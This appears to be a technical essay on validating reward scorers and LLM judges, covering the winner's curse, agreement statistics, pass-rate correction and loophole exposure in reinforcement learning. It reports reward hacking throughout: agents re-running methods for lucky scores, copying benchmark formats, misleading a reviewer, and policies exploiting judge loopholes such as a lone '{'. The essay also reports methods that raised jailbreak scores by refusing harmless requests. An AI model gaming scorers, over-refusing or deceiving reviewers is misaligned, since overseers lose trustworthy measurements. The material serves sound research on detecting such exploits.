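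A measure kept out of the training objective can still become less informative. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports 2026 experiments at Aether Research that trained a model against one measure at a time and tracked several others. Some of the others became worse at separating honest work from reward hacking, although training against a strong monitor made most of them better. In some cases, a held-out measure gave reward hacking lower suspicion scores than before but still scored it as more suspicious than honest work, so a new threshold could make the measure useful again. The experiments used one small model and one kind of coding task, so the individual effects are uncertain. They suggest that a developer needs evidence, for each pair of measures, that training on one leaves the other informative.

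### Choosing the best score is also optimisation

A developer who never trains on a test can still overuse it by selecting models based on their test scores. MacDermott's filter accepts the first model that scores above a threshold. Developers more often compare many checkpoints, keep the best, and use its score to decide what to try next.

Suppose 16 models each have a true success rate of 80%, and the developer gives each a test of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, a figure used in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). The top model will therefore score about 87% on average, even though it is no better than the others. With four models the expected top score is about 84%, and with 16 models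 and 400 questions it is about 83.5%. A developer who requires 85% before release will usually find a model that qualifies among the 16 on the 100-question test, although none of them has a true success rate that high.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. It is regressional Goodhart applied to the choice between models.

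Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a small, reused test. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In a smaller experiment that started from an already competent instruction, the score on 16 test questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results.

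Sampling noise biases the top score on a test upward, even when the test is kept secret. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 public benchmarks were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, slightly more than the median improvement of 0.8 points when a new model took the lead in 2025. The bias among closely matched models shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

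The remedy is to use different questions for choosing a model and for reporting its quality. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of candidates after the search and repeatedly split a fresh pool of questions in two. They use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. The average over the splits estimates how well this way of choosing, rather than a single winner, performs on new questions. More simply, Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a real improvement, and detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

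A developer needs at least three groups of measures: some for training, some for choosing between models, and some that influence neither. Checking the third group during a run can reveal early that its results are diverging from those of the training measures, but each decision based on those results makes the group more like the measures used to choose between models.

### Automated researchers optimising alignment benchmarks

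Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this division on a large scale in a 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would make small open-weight models safer. They studied ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

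For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and they could not train the model on benchmark data or a stronger model's answers.

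For each benchmark, the study calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents optimised the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on another would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3.

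Chen and colleagues kept two further measures from the agents: a hidden benchmark for each failure, and an auditing tool called Petri. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the failure over one, three or five turns of conversation, and a judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They used the hidden benchmark to select which of the leading methods went on to the audit and to tests on larger models. In these main experiments, they used Petri only as the final test.

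For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the optimised scores, though some hidden benchmarks tested this more strictly than others. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising, while the one for prompt injection was a separate benchmark with a different task format. The audits used new scenarios, but the same language model was both auditor and judge, so anything it consistently missed could affect every audit result.

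The number of benchmarks a team optimised mattered a great deal. When one team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but on two others it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed only 2.0% of it, respectively. Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark and improved on it, but the winning methods' average change on tests the teams had not optimised was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

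These failures are evidence against a simple reading of MacDermott's distinction. The agents used the benchmark scores to choose between finished models and to decide what to try next, not to train the models. The winning methods were still specific to one benchmark, so a directed search over training methods can exploit a measure in much the same way as training on it.

An easy way to raise a jailbreak score is to refuse more requests of every kind. Chen and colleagues added a check for this in the jailbreak experiment. On one benchmark, methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, models answered only 6% of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58%.

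The main experiments also excluded methods that clearly damaged general ability, but that check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The safety gains may therefore have come with a loss of general ability that the check was too coarse to confirm.

For two of the failures, the study audited methods from across the range of benchmark scores. Lower audit ratings are safer:

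| Rank among accepted methods | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the audited gain, and moving from there to the top added little or nothing. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the gain levels off, because four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow improvement. The lowest-ranked deception method improved on every optimised benchmark but did worse in the audit than the untrained model.

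The agents also beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. The hidden benchmark provides some protection against this bias, because the ranking that picked the top method did not use it.

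Some agents exploited this noise deliberately. A language-model monitor and a follow-up review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer of their proposals; some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor could detect, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

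Further experiments optimised models for the audit score itself. In one, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model's combined Petri rating on ten kinds of harm, with limits on excessive refusal and other side effects. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best submission within the limits scored 21.6. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65% on the audit, close to the released model's 72%. Because these runs optimised for the audit, their scores are weaker evidence of alignment than the audit scores in the main study, where Petri played no part in the search.

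## Checking the scorer against human judgement

The direct way to check whether a scorer tracks the intended goal is to have people and the scorer grade the same answers, then count the disagreements. Keeping a measure out of training does not show that it tracks the goal, so held-out measures need this check too.

### The steps of a validation

1. Define the criterion so that people and the scorer can apply the same one. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, the human annotators worked from the codebook that was also the LLM judge's prompt.
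2. Sample answers at random from those the scorer will grade. If an important kind is rare, sample more of it and weight the results by how common each kind is.
3. Have at least two people label the answers independently, without seeing each other's labels, the scorer's verdicts or the name of the model. In the same study, one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.
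4. Measure how far the people agree with each other. This indicates how clear the criterion is and how much agreement to expect from a scorer.
5. Tune the scorer on labelled answers set aside for that purpose. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even reading through the disagreements and adjusting the prompt as tuning.
6. Freeze the scorer and compare it with people on the remaining labelled answers, which nobody has used for tuning.

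The human labels need checking too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that imported contract reviewers' decisions. It recorded a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses therefore appeared to be wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

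### What the agreement statistics measure

Suppose people and a scorer each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| People reject | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers on which the scorer and people give the same verdict, here 85%. That is lower than the 90% a scorer would get by accepting every answer.

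*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of answers and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so p_e is 78%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / 0.22, or about 0.32. The scorer that accepts everything gets a kappa of zero.

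The *true-accept rate* is the share of good answers that the scorer accepts, here 80 of 90, or 89%. The *false-accept rate* is the share of bad answers it accepts, here 5 of 10, or 50%. The false-accept rate matters most in training because the policy is rewarded for each bad answer the scorer accepts. With only ten bad answers, the 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from about 24% to 76%, which is a good reason to include extra bad answers in the sample.

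Two scorers can agree with people about equally often but make opposite errors. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared two AI judges' verdicts on financial answers with a human's labels. DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%, but DeepSeek tended to reject answers the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the human rejected. The paper reported DeepSeek's verdicts partly because its errors made the results conservative. A developer choosing a training scorer might also prefer the stricter judge, even if it agreed with people slightly less often.

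*Correlation* suits numerical scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scorer's numbers follow a straight-line relationship with people's. In the table, it is about 0.33 if acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Adding a constant to every score leaves correlation unchanged. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

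A constant offset is harmless in GRPO training, but it would invalidate a rule that a model must score at least 0.8 before release. Even a scorer that correlates well with people across the whole sample can be useless for training. It may score answers to easy questions high and answers to hard questions low, but be unable to tell which of four answers to the same question is best. A developer who plans to use GRPO should therefore measure correlation among answers to the same prompt.

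Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how much the choice of statistic matters. They ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, which contains 2,391 human comparisons between chatbot answers, raw agreement (which they call exact match) exceeded kappa by 38.6 points on average. A judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

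Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. A person comparing two answers can prefer either one or call a tie, and if chance agreement is therefore one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.48. Norman and colleagues counted exact match only where the person had picked a winner, but their kappa appears to include ties. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, and 10 on RewardBench, so the same percentage agreement can correspond to quite different kappas on different benchmarks.

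Judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. Giving the same verdict every time doesn't make a judge accurate either. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, but when Norman and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders, its choices between the first and second position were 19 points from an even split.

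### Agreement on the tuning data

The code-quality judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed exactly with senior engineers on 12 of the 15 code directories used to tune it (80%). With the same prompt, it agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15 and their results didn't change, the judge agreed with the engineers on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

The comparison cannot show whether the fall came from overfitting to the 15 directories, the most obvious explanation, because a model labelled the other 39. Some of the fall may reflect differences between that model and the engineers. The 80% was also imprecise, since 12 matches out of 15 has a 95% interval from about 55% to 93%.

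The 51.9% may be slightly inflated, because it was the best of six rounds measured on the same 54 directories. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve on the original 46.3%. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, when the judge had to write its reasons before its score.

### How far people agree with each other

A kappa of 0.5 can mean that the scorer is poor or that people also find the criterion hard to apply. For the finest distinctions in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. The judge agreed with a person about as well as a second person did, so improving the judge would probably require a clearer criterion first.

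Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, found something similar when they tested whether models abandon a position under philosophical argument. On 30 items, the kappa between two people was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them ranged from 0.405 to 0.469. On a larger set of 152 items, the judge's kappa with human labels was 0.514. Most of the disagreements were about partial capitulation, and one side saw a firm stand while the other saw a full surrender in only 2.6% of cases. The human baseline is rough, since the two people agreed on 21 of 30 items, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 52% to 83%.

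Even if the judge matched people precisely, it would not be interchangeable with them, because its mistakes are more likely than theirs to follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

Han and colleagues turned the human baseline into a formal test. Three annotators and 54 language models graded 1,994 answers against reference answers. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Han and colleagues then calculated

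z = (judge's mean kappa with the three people − mean kappa between people) / standard deviation of kappa between people

A judge counted as human-like if z was between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if z was above 1. The overall kappa between people was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the correlation test. Of those 36, 27 also passed the agreement test, 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent, while the other nine failed it despite their strong correlations.

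The boundaries are less reliable than the formula suggests. Three annotators form only three pairs, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a different set of annotators could move many judges across a boundary. Comparing an answer with a reference is also easier than judging an open-ended answer without one.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a super-consistent judge may be more reliable than people or may have oversimplified the task. To see how oversimplifying can raise agreement, suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and 40% prefer the reverse. Two people chosen at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the blunt answer ignores the preference of the 40%, but it agrees with a random person 60% of the time and with the majority label every time, so it appears to beat the human baseline.

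The baseline therefore has to be measured in the same way as the judge's agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with labels combined from five experts, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. For the validity of a proposed law, the judge's kappa was 0.82 and the experts' ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. Combining labels removes some individual error, which made agreement easier for the judge. The paper also reports the judge's agreement with each expert separately, 0.66 to 0.88 across the criteria, which is a fairer comparison.

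*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) applied this principle to three software-engineering benchmarks. It held out one human rater and compared both that person and the judge with the remaining raters, separately for items with different levels of human agreement. Overall, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person. GPT-4-turbo seemed better than people at judging the content of code summaries that divided the raters, but a control using only human ratings produced the same apparent advantage.

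*AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It compares agreement among people alone with agreement in a panel that includes the model. The paper checked the test on images with known labels, using 45 combinations of model and prompt. All eight that passed were at least as accurate as the average person, and 36 of the 37 that failed were less accurate. The paper advises against using the test when people agree very little.

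### When people have good reasons to disagree

Human raters sometimes disagree because the rubric is vague or the labelling is careless, which a clearer rubric or better rater training can fix. On other criteria, raters understand the question but have different preferences, for example about how blunt a medical answer should be or how readily a model should refuse a risky request.

Majority labels are a poor target for such criteria. In the example of blunt and gentle answers, a scorer that copies the majority would have excellent validation results, but it would reward the blunt answer every time. Training against it can make nearly 100% of the model's answers blunt, even though the preference for blunt answers was only 60%.

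When raters disagree about a criterion, a developer can separate out the parts they agree on. Raters who disagree about tone may still agree on whether an answer names the symptoms that need urgent care. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also recommends keeping the individual labels and reporting agreement separately for contested items. If a criterion remains contested, someone has to choose which preference the model should follow, and should state that choice explicitly rather than leave it hidden in a pooled label.

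### Correcting the pass rate

Developers often want to know what share of a model's answers are good, and the scorer's pass rate is a biased estimate of it. Let θ be the true share of good answers, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. The pass rate p combines good answers that the scorer accepts with bad ones that it accepts:

p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

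With the table's numbers, this gives (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.889 − 0.50) = 0.90, the share that people accepted. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction remains accurate when the model's quality changes, as long as t and f stay the same. If true quality falls from 90% to 60%, the pass rate falls to 73.3%, and the correction returns 60%.

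Dividing by t − f, which is 0.389 in the table, also magnifies every error, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes 2.6 points in the estimate. Using the table's 100 labels to correct a very large number of verdicts gives a standard error of about 9 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 3 points, so here the developer would do better to ignore the scorer. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be more than about 85% accurate before correcting its verdicts can give a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, met their condition for correction to be more precise, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

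The correction expires when the accept rates change. Suppose training lowers true quality from 90% to 60% and raises the false-accept rate from 50% to 90%, while the true-accept rate stays at 88.9%. The new pass rate is

0.889 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.893

The reported pass rate climbs from 85% to about 89% while the model gets much worse. Applying the old correction makes the estimate even less accurate, raising it to 101%.

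A fixed scorer's false-accept rate can rise like this because the rate depends on which bad answers it scores. Suppose half the original bad answers contained obvious errors, which the scorer rejected, and half contained confident fabrications, which it accepted. Training discourages the obvious errors and rewards the fabrications. The scorer still treats each kind as before, but most of the remaining bad answers are now fabrications, which it accepts.

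*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's accept rates differed between models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same accept rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with t − f at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

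Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the models can share a correction. In mathematics, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. A late training checkpoint is in effect a different model from the one the developer started with, so the same caution applies to sharing a correction between them.

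### Combining a few human labels with many scores

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the scorer's error afresh from a small random sample of the answers under study. In its simplest form,

estimate = average score on all answers + average (human label − score) on the labelled sample

Suppose the scorer passes 89% of 1,000 answers from the degraded model above. People label a random 50 of them and accept 30, while the scorer accepts 45 of the same 50. Adding the difference between these two rates to the scorer's overall pass rate gives an estimate of 89% + (60% − 90%) = 59%, close to the true 60%. With labels from before training, when people accepted 90% and the scorer 85%, the same method would give 94%. The newer labels show the drop in quality, provided that the trained model has not become better at misleading the people who grade it.

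Arawjo's guidance covers how many labels to collect and how good the judge must be. If people label N_lab of N answers and the squared correlation between judge and human is ρ², the combined data are worth about as many human labels as

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab / N)]

With a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 scores give about as much information as 47 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition being compared, which here would mean each checkpoint, and sets 15 as the minimum. A ρ² of 0.4 makes the scorer worth using, but below 0.2 the developer should rely on the human labels alone. The scorer in the table has a ρ² of only 0.11, so using it with 30 human labels would add about as much information as three more labels.

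Arawjo insists on the correction no matter how well the judge agrees with people, and shows why with 860 essays by English learners that trained raters had scored. The essays covered four topics, and the raters' scores did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.47, where p is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if there were none). The average score of six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with people, which is usually described as substantial agreement. Yet the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, it produced a false finding 5% of the time, the intended rate.

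In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a five-point scale, uncorrected tests gave the most false findings when agreement was very high, around 0.8 to 0.9. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically certain when the judge has little random error. A developer comparing two checkpoints runs the same risk if the later one writes more in the style the judge prefers.

### The limits of agreement on ordinary answers

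All these statistics are averages over the answers in the sample. If the sample comes from the model before training, a high kappa shows that the scorer agrees with human judges on the mistakes that model usually makes. It provides little evidence of how the scorer handles mistakes that are rare at first but that training will reward.

Suppose a phrase makes a judge accept any answer, and it appears in one ordinary answer in 10,000. A random sample of 500 answers would miss it 95% of the time, and catching a single example would barely change the agreement rate. During reinforcement learning, the model generates far more than 500 answers, and each reward for using the phrase makes the model more likely to use it again.

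The code judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had weaknesses that a policy could exploit without any special phrase. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, praising its idiomatic style, while the human expert gave it 1. It also gave 4 to a library that contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error, calling the error handling defensive. Training against this judge would reward tidy code but do little to encourage releasing memory or reporting errors. Random sampling finds such weaknesses only if they are already common, so the developer also has to probe for them deliberately.

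## Testing the scorer on answers the training will favour

A scorer that agrees with people on average can still make mistakes that training will amplify. A developer can look for them beforehand by sampling answers from the starting policy and working out which ones the scorer would reinforce.

### Estimating the effect of one update

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) derives a rough estimate of whether training on a scorer will raise the reference measure. Let J be the average reference reward of the policy's answers, R(x, y) the reference reward of answer y to prompt x, and A(x, y) the advantage the scorer gives that answer.

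1. An update changes the probability of each answer by Δπ(y|x), so J changes by the average over prompts of Σ Δπ(y|x) · R(x, y), summed over all possible answers.
2. Assume that training changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current probability and its advantage: Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A(x, y), where η is the step size.
3. Substituting this into the sum turns it into an average over the policy's own answers:

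ΔJ ≈ η · E[R · A]

The expected change is thus proportional to the average product of reference reward and scorer advantage. The average must use on-policy outputs, meaning answers sampled from the current policy.

Suppose the policy writes four answers with reference rewards of 60, 70, 40 and 30, and the scorer passes only the first. The advantages are +1.73 for that answer and −0.58 for each of the others, and the average product of advantage and reference reward is about +5.8. The update should therefore raise the reference reward, even though the scorer failed the best answer. If the scorer had passed only the third answer, the average product would be about −5.8, and the update should lower the reference reward.

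Advantages sum to zero within a prompt, so subtracting the prompt's average from the reference rewards doesn't change the average product. Dividing that product by the standard deviations of the reference rewards and the advantages gives a correlation for the prompt, about 0.37 in the first case. Ye and Benton average this over prompts to get the *advantage correlation*. They found that a clean measurement takes about 1,000 graded answers, and typically used 16 answers to each of 50 or 60 prompts.

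The reference scores came from a stronger language model, not from people. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Among rubrics produced in the same way, those that correlated better with the reference at the start usually led to larger gains. Correlation was a less reliable guide when comparing different kinds of grader. Prompts that included examples of expert grading could correlate highly with the reference, yet the policy overoptimised against them sooner than against rubrics.

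The expert's scores can fall while the correlation is still positive, as they did in some of Ye and Benton's runs. They also computed a version of the estimate from the model's actual gradients, and it overwhelmingly predicted gains even while scores were falling. They suggest that quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly, through incoherence, invented facts or excessive length.

The second step of the derivation is also weak because it treats every answer separately. Suppose 50% of a policy's answers to a set of problems are right, 48% are wrong, and 2% are a stock phrase that an otherwise perfect judge wrongly marks as correct. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness is 0.96. Because the phrase is the same for every problem, rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, while learning to solve one problem may help little with the next.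 The phrase can therefore spread much faster than the estimate implies.

### Which loophole the policy finds first

Some LLM judges accept answers with no content at all, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". A developer who finds several such loopholes might assume that the policy will exploit the one the judge accepts most often. But a policy can learn only from answers it actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore rank loopholes by *exposure*, the number of rewarded answers each should produce per training step:

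exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × false-accept rate

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it merely asserts that an advanced method has confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these. In another 1% it claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer, and the judge accepts 90% of these. The first pattern produces about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewarded answers per step, and the second about 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3. The policy should therefore learn to exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

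Lyu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward, while a hidden program recorded which answers were actually correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 known patterns on 471 problems, and then how often each starting policy produced those patterns.

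Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the patterns, and control runs from a policy without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns by briefly fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each pattern. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern was used at every percentage. Together, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples.

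There were 36 main runs, including three controls. A run counted as exploited if the share of wrong answers that fitted one pattern and that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-accept rate in 6 and the highest share of answers in 2. In five of the 12, it had neither the highest false-accept rate nor the highest share of answers.

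Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-accept rate in predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-accept rate 93.7% of the time. A developer who knows only the false-accept rates can rule out most patterns.

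Overall accuracy was much less useful. One judge reached 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) on the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was fine-tuned from reached 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

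Exposure also roughly indicated when exploitation would begin. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation. Lyu and colleagues' fitted formula puts the onset at about step 87 for the first pattern in the example, and at about step 119 for the second if it were the only pattern present.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. Six of these started from policies with only two seeded patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first, and the onset fell within the predicted range. Two of the runs used the patterns and seeding shares in the example above, but the starting policies produced the second pattern only 0.4% to 0.6% of the time, so its exposure was about 0.9 to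 1.4 instead of 2.3. The researchers trained only policies whose leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next, so these runs do not show how well exposure predicts the first exploited pattern when the top two exposures are closer than that.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the patterns equally often in both sets, but GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt. In a group of eight, where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

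√[7(1 − q) / 8q]

Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and about two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap.

Rejected exploits count too. If the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time and accepts 65% of all answers, the pattern does slightly worse than average and training discourages it. Lyu and colleagues include this in a second score:

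share of answers × (f − q) / √[q(1 − q)]

where f is the pattern's false-accept rate. With q at 22%, the first pattern in the example scores 0.0188 and the second 0.0164, so the lead shrinks from 36% to 15%. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, mainly because it gave lower ranks to patterns on easy problems. A developer should therefore measure the judge's acceptance rate separately for prompts of different difficulty.

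This comparison also explains why one loophole can replace another. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, q approaches 61% and the pattern gains little more. If the policy still writes an answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time, that answer is now well above average. In four of the two-pattern runs, the first pattern to win had the lower false-accept rate. The other pattern had replaced it by step 300 in three of those four.

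Fixing only the most exposed loophole may therefore achieve little. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern. When they blocked the pattern the model had exploited in the original run, the model began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit in three of the four runs. The prediction failed in the other run because the predicted pattern had a false-accept rate of 30% but the judge accepted 26% of all answers, so using the pattern gave almost no advantage.

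*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) provides separate evidence that hard prompts deserve more checking. In a programming task where about a quarter of the answers already exploited a weak verifier, it used a stronger verifier to check some of the answers the weak one had passed. When it started with the groups that had the fewest passes, exploitation fell to nearly zero within about ten steps. Random selection used about twice as many checks and left exploitation at 36% to 56%. Starting with the groups that had the fewest passes worked only when an exposed exploit received less reward than an ordinary failure.

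### Loopholes nobody has listed

The small policy and the artificial seeding limit what Lyu and colleagues' results show about larger models. Their audit also covers only known patterns. To find others, a developer can have people label a random sample of the starting policy's answers and group the wrong ones that the scorer accepts. A loophole with an exposure of 1.92 appears in 0.75% of answers, so a sample of 500 would contain about four examples on average and miss the loophole only 2% of the time.

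Rarer loopholes become important with larger batches. If a phrase appears in one answer in 10,000 and the judge always accepts it, it earns an average of only 0.026 rewards per step in a batch of 256 answers, but five in a batch of 50,000. Nobody knows whether the threshold of 1.92 applies to batches of that size. Exposure can still help to rank the phrases that a deliberate search finds.

The direction of the scorer's errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) weakened an exact checker in several ways, measured each version's errors, and then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each one. Versions that accepted too much led to reward hacking. Errors that preserved the ranking of answers, including those of one LLM judge, did no harm.

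### Why the most accurate scorer may not be the best teacher

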